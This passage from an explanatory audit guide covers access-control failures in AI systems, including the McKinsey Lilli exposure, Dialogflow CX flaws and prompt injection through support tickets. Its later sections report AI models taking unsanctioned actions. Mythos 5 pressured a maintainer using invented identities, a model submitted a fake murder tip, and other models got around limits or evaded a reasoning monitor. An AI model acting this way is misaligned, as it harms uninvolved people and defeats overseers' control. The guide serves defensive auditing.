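McKinsey acknowledged the report on 2 March and closed the unauthenticated endpoints the same day. CodeWall published its account a week later. On 11 March, McKinsey (2026) replied that it had fixed the issue within hours. It also said that an investigation supported by a forensics firm had found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorized party had accessed client data or confidential client information.

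| CodeWall's report | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|
| Access to 46.5 million chat messages | How many of them the agent opened |
| Access to 728,000 files | Whether the agent could open the files or only see their names |
| Access to 95 prompt and model configurations | How many were system prompts |
| Access to individual employees' search histories | How many histories the agent read, and whether they included client information |

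A person close to McKinsey told the Financial Times that the firm stored the files in the second row separately and that they were "never at risk" (*McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*). CodeWall says the database also held download addresses for them. Neither side has published evidence that would settle whether the files were at risk.

The meaning of the figure 95 changed as other people repeated it. CodeWall wrote of "95 configs across 12 model types", a count that includes model configurations. A security director quoted by The Stack called them 95 writable system prompts, and so did Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026). CodeWall does say that the prompts were in the same database and that an attacker could have rewritten them, but it doesn't say that its agent changed any.

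### How much the evidence supports

In *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform*, Kiledjian considers the vulnerability credible but the claimed scope not fully proven. He objects that CodeWall blurs the difference between data its agent could have reached, data it opened and data it took away. CodeWall's figures mostly describe data the agent could have reached, while McKinsey's reply concerns data that someone accessed, so both accounts could be true.

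McKinsey's reply also covers only client information and doesn't mention employees' search histories or the prompts. Wharton misreports the reply, writing that McKinsey found no access to client data beyond the researcher's test, which suggests that the researcher did access some. McKinsey said it had found no evidence that the researcher or anyone else had accessed client data.

The reported number of chat messages is plausible as a count of database rows, but it doesn't show that anyone read the messages. CodeWall says Lilli handles more than 500,000 prompts a month. At 500,000 a month, the 38 months from January 2023 to February 2026 would have produced 19 million prompts and, with one answer each, 38 million messages, which is the same order of magnitude as the reported number.

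CodeWall sells automated security testing, and The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* describes the episode as a calling card. But CodeWall's founder told The Stack that McKinsey had proofread and amended the post before publication. If so, the post is unlikely to be pure invention, though McKinsey hasn't endorsed the figures.

Kiledjian also doubts CodeWall's claim that a changed prompt "leaves no log trail", because that depends on what the database logs and whether the firm keeps earlier versions. CodeWall gives no details of McKinsey's logging.

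### The authorization failures and the injection flaw

D'Angelo, in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, distinguishes three faults, which are the missing authentication, the injection flaw and the missing object-level check. CodeWall's description implies a fourth, that the database account behind the vulnerable endpoint had more permissions than it needed. The endpoint recorded searches, but an attacker could have used it to change prompts.

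| Fault | If McKinsey had repaired only this |
|---|---|
| 22 endpoints required no login | An employee with a login could still have used the injection flaw |
| A request could alter a database query | Strangers could still have called all 22 endpoints |
| A caller could read another employee's search history | The injection flaw would still have exposed the database |
| The search feature could write to the prompts | Strangers could still have read the messages, but not changed the prompts through this feature |

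Testing each function as each kind of caller would have found the first and third faults. A script that calls every documented endpoint without a login would have listed the 22 that didn't require one, and McKinsey staff could then have identified any that were meant to be public. The injection flaw needs its own test, because an endpoint can restrict access correctly and still build its database query unsafely. According to CodeWall's founder, McKinsey's own tools and outside testers had missed the flaw for more than two years.

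The fourth fault matters most for administrative functions. The injection flaw would have let an attacker bypass even a flawless role check on McKinsey's page for editing prompts.

### An edit permission in Google's agent platform

Companies use Google's Dialogflow CX to build customer service chatbots, which Google calls agents. Developers guide each agent with playbooks, which can contain the developers' own code. A company can give someone permission to edit playbooks for only one agent, and an administrator might reasonably assume that this person cannot affect other agents.

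Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (2026) reported in July that a person with permission to edit one Google Cloud agent could read the conversations of other agents in the same project and send messages in their name, such as a request to re-enter a password. This was possible because Google ran the playbook code of all agents in a project in one shared environment, and code from one agent could alter that environment. Varonis, a security company, demonstrated this in its own Google Cloud environment.

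Only agents that used custom code shared the environment, but Varonis warns in its summary that attackers could take control of "every agent in the same GCP project". That claim is broader than Varonis' own technical account, and SecurityWeek's *Google Dialogflow CX Bug Allowed Attackers to Hijack AI Conversations* repeats it. The Hacker News' *Rogue Agent Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Hijack Google Dialogflow CX Chatbots* (2026) makes the custom-code limit clear and adds that an attacker first needed the edit permission.

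Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025. Google released a first update in April 2026 and finished the repair in June. Google told Axios that it knew of no indication that customers had been compromised and that customers needed to take no action (*Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations*, 2026). However, Varonis writes that it and Google both recommend reviewing past playbook updates. The two statements are consistent if Google meant that customers had nothing to install.

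However, a review may not find much. Google's logs recorded that someone had updated a playbook but not exactly what had changed, and an attacker could have restored the original text afterwards. The lack of known victims is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the logs were complete.

Researchers have found similar problems elsewhere in Dialogflow CX:

- People who could edit an agent's connections to outside services could gain project-level privileges, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-12952* (2025).
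- People who could edit its tools could run other Google Cloud services without explicit permission, as Tenable's *TRA-2025-48* reports.
- A missing authorization check on importing playbooks could let users with certain roles take over a project, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4764* (2026).

Tenable explains that some tools ran under Dialogflow's own service identity, which had broad permissions. Someone editing an agent could therefore use permissions they didn't have themselves, like the compiler's user in Hardy's confused deputy example.

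For each editing permission, an auditor should ask what the edited item can do and whose authority it runs under. If the shop's staff could edit tools, the matrix might list this as changing a setting, but a new tool could use the service account to read every order.

### Trying each function as each lower role

The published test for administrative functions works like the one for tool calls. AppSec Labs tells testers to take every request made from a privileged account and repeat it as each less privileged user and without logging in. This tests whether the server decides who has access, since the website may only be hiding the button.

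Comparing two customers, as in the refund tests, matters less here because the shop's six settings belong to the whole product. It would matter for a setting that belongs to one user, such as one for a personal agent.

The auditor, acting as an administrator, makes a harmless change to each of the shop's settings on a separate copy of the product. A visitor, a customer and a staff member then try the same changes.

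| Setting | Harmless change | What the wrong person could do |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Add an invented word to the greeting | Tell the assistant to ask customers for their passwords |
| Enabled tools | Switch on a tool that does nothing | Give customers a tool meant for staff |
| Tool server keys | Create a key with no permissions | Call the tool server without using the assistant |
| Account roles | Promote a spare test account | Become an administrator |
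| Sources open to search | Add an empty folder | Open unpublished documents to every customer |
| Log retention | Change 90 days to 91 | Delete the record of an earlier change |

Under the matrix, the administrator's 6 changes should succeed and the other 18 should be refused. After each refusal, the auditor should use an administrator account to confirm that the setting hasn't changed. The auditor should test changes to account roles last, because if the staff member manages to make their own account an administrator's, it can't be used for the remaining tests.

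The shop's rule covers only changing settings, not reading them. The shop still has to decide who may read each of the six settings, which adds 24 cells. A tool server key should be hidden from nearly everyone, while staff might have a good reason to read the system prompt. In Open WebUI, a program for running an AI assistant on one's own servers, ordinary users could read a system prompt that an administrator had set, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-45351* (2026). Whether that does any harm depends on what the prompt contains.

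People may also be able to change a setting through more than one route. Open WebUI checked ownership when people edited a model's configuration through the ordinary routes, but not when they imported one. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-44562* (2026), anyone with permission to import could overwrite any existing model's configuration, including, according to vuln.today's *CVE-2026-44562*, its system prompt and the list of people allowed to use it. An administrator who granted that permission probably thought it only allowed people to add models. Google's playbook import also lacked a check, so imports should be tested separately, as should any functions for restoring backups or editing in bulk.

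### Refusing whatever nobody has allowed

A matrix can list only the functions that somebody knows about. For the rest, the shop has to rely on denying access by default. OWASP's advice, reproduced in *Broken Function Level Authorization*, is to require an explicit grant to a specific role for every function.

Developers who have to remember to add each access check can miss some, as happened in an early version of Open WebUI. OSV's security report on that version, *GHSA-4vg5-rp28-gvjf*, found that the program had a correct function for checking a user's role but used it at only one endpoint. An auditor who read only that function would have thought the program checked roles properly. If the program had denied access by default, the other endpoints would have refused everyone.

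The auditor can check the shop's default in two ways on the test copy. The first is to create a role with no permissions and try every request as a user with that role. The product should refuse all of them except those it allows visitors to make. The second is to have a developer add a harmless function without an access rule, then call it as each of the four kinds of caller. The product should refuse even the administrator, because nobody has granted access yet.

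The second test catches a mistake that the first can miss. Some products deny access by default only for one group of routes, such as those under the settings page, so a function that a developer adds elsewhere may be unprotected. The auditor should therefore repeat the test wherever the shop's developers normally add functions, including the tool server. nginx-ui's seven tools for making changes were behind an endpoint that its developers had added later.

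### Who may change the checks

The gateway program LiteLLM let any logged-in user use a function that changes its configuration, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-35029* (2026). A user could take over more privileged accounts this way. Version 1.83.0 fixed this by requiring the administrator role, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2597*.

But until version 1.83.10, users could make themselves administrators. NVD's *CVE-2026-47102* (2026) describes an account-update function that correctly limited users to their own accounts but let them change any field, including their role. In the versions between the two fixes, an auditor who tried to change the configuration as an ordinary user would have been refused and recorded a pass, even though a user who could reach the account function could first become an administrator and then make the same change.

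When auditors test every function as every lower role, they therefore also have to try changing the roles themselves. Y-Security's *Testing for Privilege Escalation* (2021), a copy of a chapter from OWASP's testing guide, asks testers to verify that users can't modify their own privileges. For the shop, the auditor should try this through the account-roles setting and every function that edits a profile, creates an account or imports a list of users. The auditor should also check whether lower roles can change approval rules. If the shop required a manager's approval for refunds above a limit, a staff member who could raise that limit could issue large refunds without approval.

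The shop must also decide what one administrator may do alone. Its current rule would let an administrator promote a friend or rewrite the prompt without telling anybody, much as the xAI employee did in February 2025. If the shop requires a second person's approval, the auditor should try to make a change without it, both through the settings page and through whatever emergency route the developers use.

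Software accounts can change settings too. The auditor should ask for a list of every database account that can write to the prompts or roles, then log in as the tool server's service account on the test copy and try to edit both. That account only needs to read and change orders, so the database should refuse both edits.

Wharton recommends keeping earlier versions of prompts, recording who changes them and being able to reverse unauthorized changes. To test this, the auditor can change the greeting as an administrator, change it back, and ask the shop for a record of both edits with the old and new wording. A record that shows only that someone updated the prompt would leave the shop in the same position as Google's customers. The shop should also keep these records where its administrators can't delete them. Otherwise, anyone who can shorten log retention could remove the evidence of their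 own changes.

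## What an audit result covers, and for how long

The auditor now has a result for most cells of the shop's access matrix. The shop's managers will probably read only a summary, and they have to use it to decide whether the assistant can stay in service.

### Two summaries of one audit

A summary might read, "We tested the assistant's access controls in November 2026 and have no critical findings." This could be true even if the auditor tried only three tools or rated a serious flaw "high" instead of "critical", and managers reading it would have no way to tell.

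Here is a fuller summary of the same invented audit.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Product | Release 5.3 on a test copy, using model version 8 and the July 2026 version of MCP |
| Accounts | A visitor with no login, customers Ana and Ben, one staff member, one administrator |
| Routes | 23 found, 19 tested; the tool server's old address and three internal routes remain untested |

| Part of the assistant | Cells | Passed | Failed | No rule yet | Not tested |
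|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools that take a record identifier | 64 | 45 | 1 | 10 | 8 |
| Tools that take no identifier | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Document sources | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Settings | 24 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 112 | 85 | 4 | 11 | 12 |

The four failed cells come from three faults. A customer can refund another customer's order, and a customer's search of the archive returns other people's conversations. An unpublished help article reaches both visitors and customers because someone saved it in a public folder.

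In the 11 cells with no rule, the product refused 10 requests and allowed one, a staff member's refund of their own order. The auditor didn't test 12 other cells. Eight were for visitors, and the auditor couldn't test them because the test copy couldn't create orders or tickets without an account. The other 4 were for log retention, and the auditor skipped them because the test copy shared its log storage with the live product.

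The auditor tested 89 cells against a rule, and 85 of them (about 96%) passed. The audit report shouldn't lead with that percentage, because one of the four failures lets any customer refund any order. The passes apply only to the routes tested. If the tool server's old address has no login check, many of the same requests could succeed there.

A manager can use this summary to ask for the request, response and account used in any of the 85 passes, and to decide whether the untested parts matter enough to delay a release.

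A search for past incidents needs the same kind of statement. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. It had scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. In August it discovered that this set was incomplete and that the missing transcripts contained a fourth incident. Anthropic had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, so the gap was in the inventory of transcripts to scan.

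Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Claude found no further cases as severe as the four. Based on Anthropic's published figures, Claude reviewed only about 2% of the transcripts, so the result depends heavily on the initial scan.

### Rating severity

The severity of a missing check depends on how the product is set up. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw that Manifold Security found in Claude for Chrome, an assistant that works inside a web browser. The assistant started certain tasks when it detected a click but didn't check that the user had made it. Manifold rated the flaw high severity by default, and critical if the user had allowed the assistant to act without asking.

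The auditor should find out where the money goes when someone exploits the shop's refund flaw. If refunds always return to the card that paid, Ana can cost the shop money but can't take any herself. If she can name another account, she can steal the money. The auditor should also report how easily Ana could learn Ben's order number, whether there is a limit on refunds, and whether anyone would notice.

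The archive flaw may deserve a higher rating than its test result suggests. The shop might recover a mistaken refund, but it can't take back Ben's conversation once it appears in an answer to Ana.

A rating should come with these reasons and the settings it depends on. That way, if the shop later removes a staff approval step for refunds, its managers will know to reconsider the rating.

### Retesting a repair

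After the developers repair the refund tool, the auditor should rerun every refund test in the matrix, including Ana's request for Ben's refund, in case the repair also blocks legitimate users, as OpenEMR's did.

The size of the retest depends on what the developers changed. If they changed only the refund tool, the auditor needs to repeat its 8 cells. If they changed code that all 8 record tools use, the auditor needs to repeat 64 cells. In both cases, the retest has to include every route to the affected tools.

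The auditor should then look for the same fault in similar functions. For refunds, these include cancelling an order, starting a return and refunding several orders at once. Apache InLong's incomplete repair shows why this check is useful.

The report should state whether the developers only reported a fix or the auditor retested it on a specific release, such as 5.4. The shop can also add the failed request to the automatic tests that run before each release, as nginx-ui's maintainers did, so that a later change can't bring the fault back unnoticed.

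### What the logs must record

Suppose a refund goes wrong months later. The payment company's log lists the tool server as the requester. To learn who authorized the refund, the shop needs to connect that entry to a person, an agent and a decision.

Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, recommends that every authorization log separately identify the person, the agent, and the running program that carries out the action. A log that records only a shared service account doesn't show which person or agent was involved. An entry for Ana's repeated request might contain the following:

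| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Person | Ana, through her customer account |
| Agent | Shop assistant, release 5.4, model version 8 |
| Program | Tool server, using its service account |
| Action | Refund of Ben's order |
| Authority presented | Ana's token, which permits refunds |
| Decision | Refused, because the order belongs to another account |
| Request number | The same number as in the application's and database's logs |

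The last field lets an investigator follow one request through several systems. The record of an allowed refund should also include a reference to any approval. Bhushan points out that a valid token doesn't prove that a tool call matches what the person delegated, so an investigator also needs the person's original request, kept under the same access rules as other customer conversations.

Many organizations doubt that they could conduct such an investigation. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reports on an October survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 70% of whom said that AI in their organizations now handles decisions and actions alone that a person would have had to approve the year before. Although 84% said they could see how AI systems access data and systems, only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

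If all respondents answered both questions, between 21% and 51% both have removed some human approvals and can't audit every action. The respondents described their own organizations, and nobody tested their logs, so the true share with complete records could be lower than 49%. Zorz's article includes comments from an executive at Illumio, which sells software for limiting what systems can reach and would benefit from concern about the results.

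Cequence, which sells protection for APIs and AI agents, found a similar gap in a survey with the research firm Enterprise Management Associates. Of the respondents, 94% trusted that their agents didn't have excessive permissions, but only 33% enforced this.

### Actions that pass every access check

Suppose the shop repairs all three faults and fills in the missing rules. A staff member then asks the assistant to summarize a support ticket, and text in the ticket causes the model to issue a refund. Every access check passes because the staff member is allowed to issue that refund, but they wanted only a summary, so the assistant has become another confused deputy.

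Willison (2026) describes this risk in Claude's chat product, which can remember past conversations and open web pages. A page can contain hostile instructions, and opening a web address can send data out. Anthropic had limited the tool to addresses that the user typed or that a search returned. This was sensible because it restricted where data could go without requiring the model to recognize every hostile instruction, but a researcher found a way around it.

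A model can also go beyond its task when nobody has tried to mislead it. Two sets of published incidents from 2026 show how, though they involve different kinds of permission.

### The UK cyber tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests what advanced models could do in a cyberattack. In July 2026 it asked seven models to find protected data in a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* counted 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs.

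| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented the model from succeeding.

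AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools, so they didn't break out of their test environment. It had also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, and had not specifically told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe the task had no solution within its limits. But AISI saw similar conduct in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed, so the faulty prompt doesn't fully explain the conduct.

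The other five models took no unsanctioned actions in their 44 runs, which is weak evidence that they would behave better than Mythos 5. If the runs were split equally, each model had about nine. A model that took unsanctioned actions as often as Mythos 5 would still have about a 12% chance of taking none in nine runs. That calculation assumes independent runs, and these weren't fully independent because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

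Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls such conduct "genie behavior". Bhushan calls it an authority failure, because the agent could do more than AISI meant it to. This describes AISI's side of the tests well, but the people who received the messages and code had given no permission, and GitHub, which hosted the software project, confirmed that some of the actions broke its terms.

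### Anthropic's report on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers less severe conduct, some of it during ordinary internal work. It groups the actions into four categories:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
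- using link-shortening services to get around limits in Claude's tool for opening web pages

Some cases involved US federal, state and local government websites. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency. It judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

Only the submission of a false tip through a public web form is a clear example of an action that access checks would allow. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent example tasks and perform them on randomly chosen web pages. One page had a public form for tips about an unsolved murder, and the model submitted a tip it had made up. Its instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. The police website accepts tips from anyone, so even a perfect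 access check would have allowed the submission.

In the other three categories, the model got around a limit, and some of those limits were weak access controls. In one case, Mythos 5 found working tokens in the settings file of a local government's map and used them to query the server behind the map. An auditor of that map would report the exposed tokens, whatever Anthropic did about its model. An organization can no longer assume that only a determined attacker will find such a gap, since an agent may find it while trying to finish an ordinary task.

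The false tip also shows that a record is of little use if nobody reviews it. The model submitted the tip on 18 July, and Bot Mutiny, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later. Philadelphia police had treated it as spam, but The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that US authorities criticized the company for the delay. An audit should therefore check what the logs contain, who reviews them and how soon.

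### Whether narrower permissions are enough

One view is that narrower permissions would contain most of the harm. Anthropic believes its four earlier incidents wouldn't have happened if test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. AISI (2026) writes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. AISI is adding detailed network controls and now requires a reason for allowing internet access.

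The same approach would help the shop. Zorz recommends an allow-list, a short list of the systems, data and actions an agent may use, enforced from outside the agent. An assistant that only summarizes tickets doesn't need the refund tool, and if it doesn't have that tool, a misleading ticket can't make it issue a refund. Yet when respondents to Zorz's survey chose their two main controls, explicitly defining what an agent may do came last, chosen by about a quarter.

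The opposing view is that permissions can't express what a person wanted. AISI's agents needed the internet to download tools, but allowing access to GitHub could also have let them submit code there, unless the controls separated reading from writing. The shop's staff need the refund tool for some tasks, and no rule about roles can determine whether a staff member intended a particular refund.

Both views are right about different parts of the problem. A permission can limit a refund to £50, restrict it to the order under discussion and require a person to approve it. The remaining risk is an unwanted refund of up to £50 on that order, if the person approves it carelessly. The shop can decide whether to accept that risk much more easily than it can predict everything a model might do with unlimited refunds.

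Monitoring can catch some of the problems that remain after an audit. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the tool call before it runs and alerts a person. Anthropic also tested a monitor that reviewed the model's written reasoning afterwards. This monitor would have missed the most serious of Anthropic's four incidents, because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated.

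A model's explanation is also poor evidence that it had permission. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 simulated security tasks built to test whether models would attack people unconnected with the task. Mythos 5 often justified its attacks with invalid arguments that the targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

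For the shop, the auditor can add tests in which every tool call is permitted but only some fit the task. For example, a staff member could ask for a summary of a harmless test ticket that mentions a refund, and the auditor would check that the assistant made no refund call. Like other tests through the chat, these need repeating, and the auditor should report a clean result under a separate heading from the 112 cells.

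### When to audit again

An audit result applies to the version and settings the auditor tested. The shop can list in advance the changes that would make part of the result out of date.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| A new tool | 8 cells if it takes a record identifier, 4 if it doesn't, on every route; also tests of what it can do together with existing tools |
| A new role | All 28 cases for that role |
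| Changed permissions for an existing role | That role's 28 cases, and any function that assigns the role |
| A protocol revision | Token checks, request headers, stored tool lists and old addresses |
| A replaced model | Tests through the chat, and tests for permitted but unwanted actions |
| Removal of a human approval step | Severity ratings, and every test of the actions that needed approval |

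If an auditor sends a request directly to the tool server, replacing the model shouldn't change the result, provided that nothing else changes. But a new model can send the server very different requests. In Anthropic's simulation of one of its incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Newer models aren't always more restrained, however. AISI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

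For its own tests, AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models. It later admitted that it hadn't revisited that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable. The shop could make the same mistake by upgrading its model while keeping permissions that it chose for a weaker one.

Some changes happen without anyone deciding to make them. Staff share files too widely, a supplier updates its server, and somebody turns on a setting during an outage and forgets to turn it off. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that testing before release is necessary but can't be the main form of control. It calls for live monitoring and "recurrent authorization", under which permission to operate has to be renewed.

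Every night, a script can use the shop's test copy to repeat the 89 tests that have a settled rule, and can repeat the harmless reads on the live product. A failure would then show up within a day. The script can't discover a route that isn't in the inventory, so the shop also needs a date for rebuilding the inventory, even if nobody has reported a change. If the next protocol revision arrives on schedule on 30 March 2027, the shop could rebuild the inventory when it adopts the new version.
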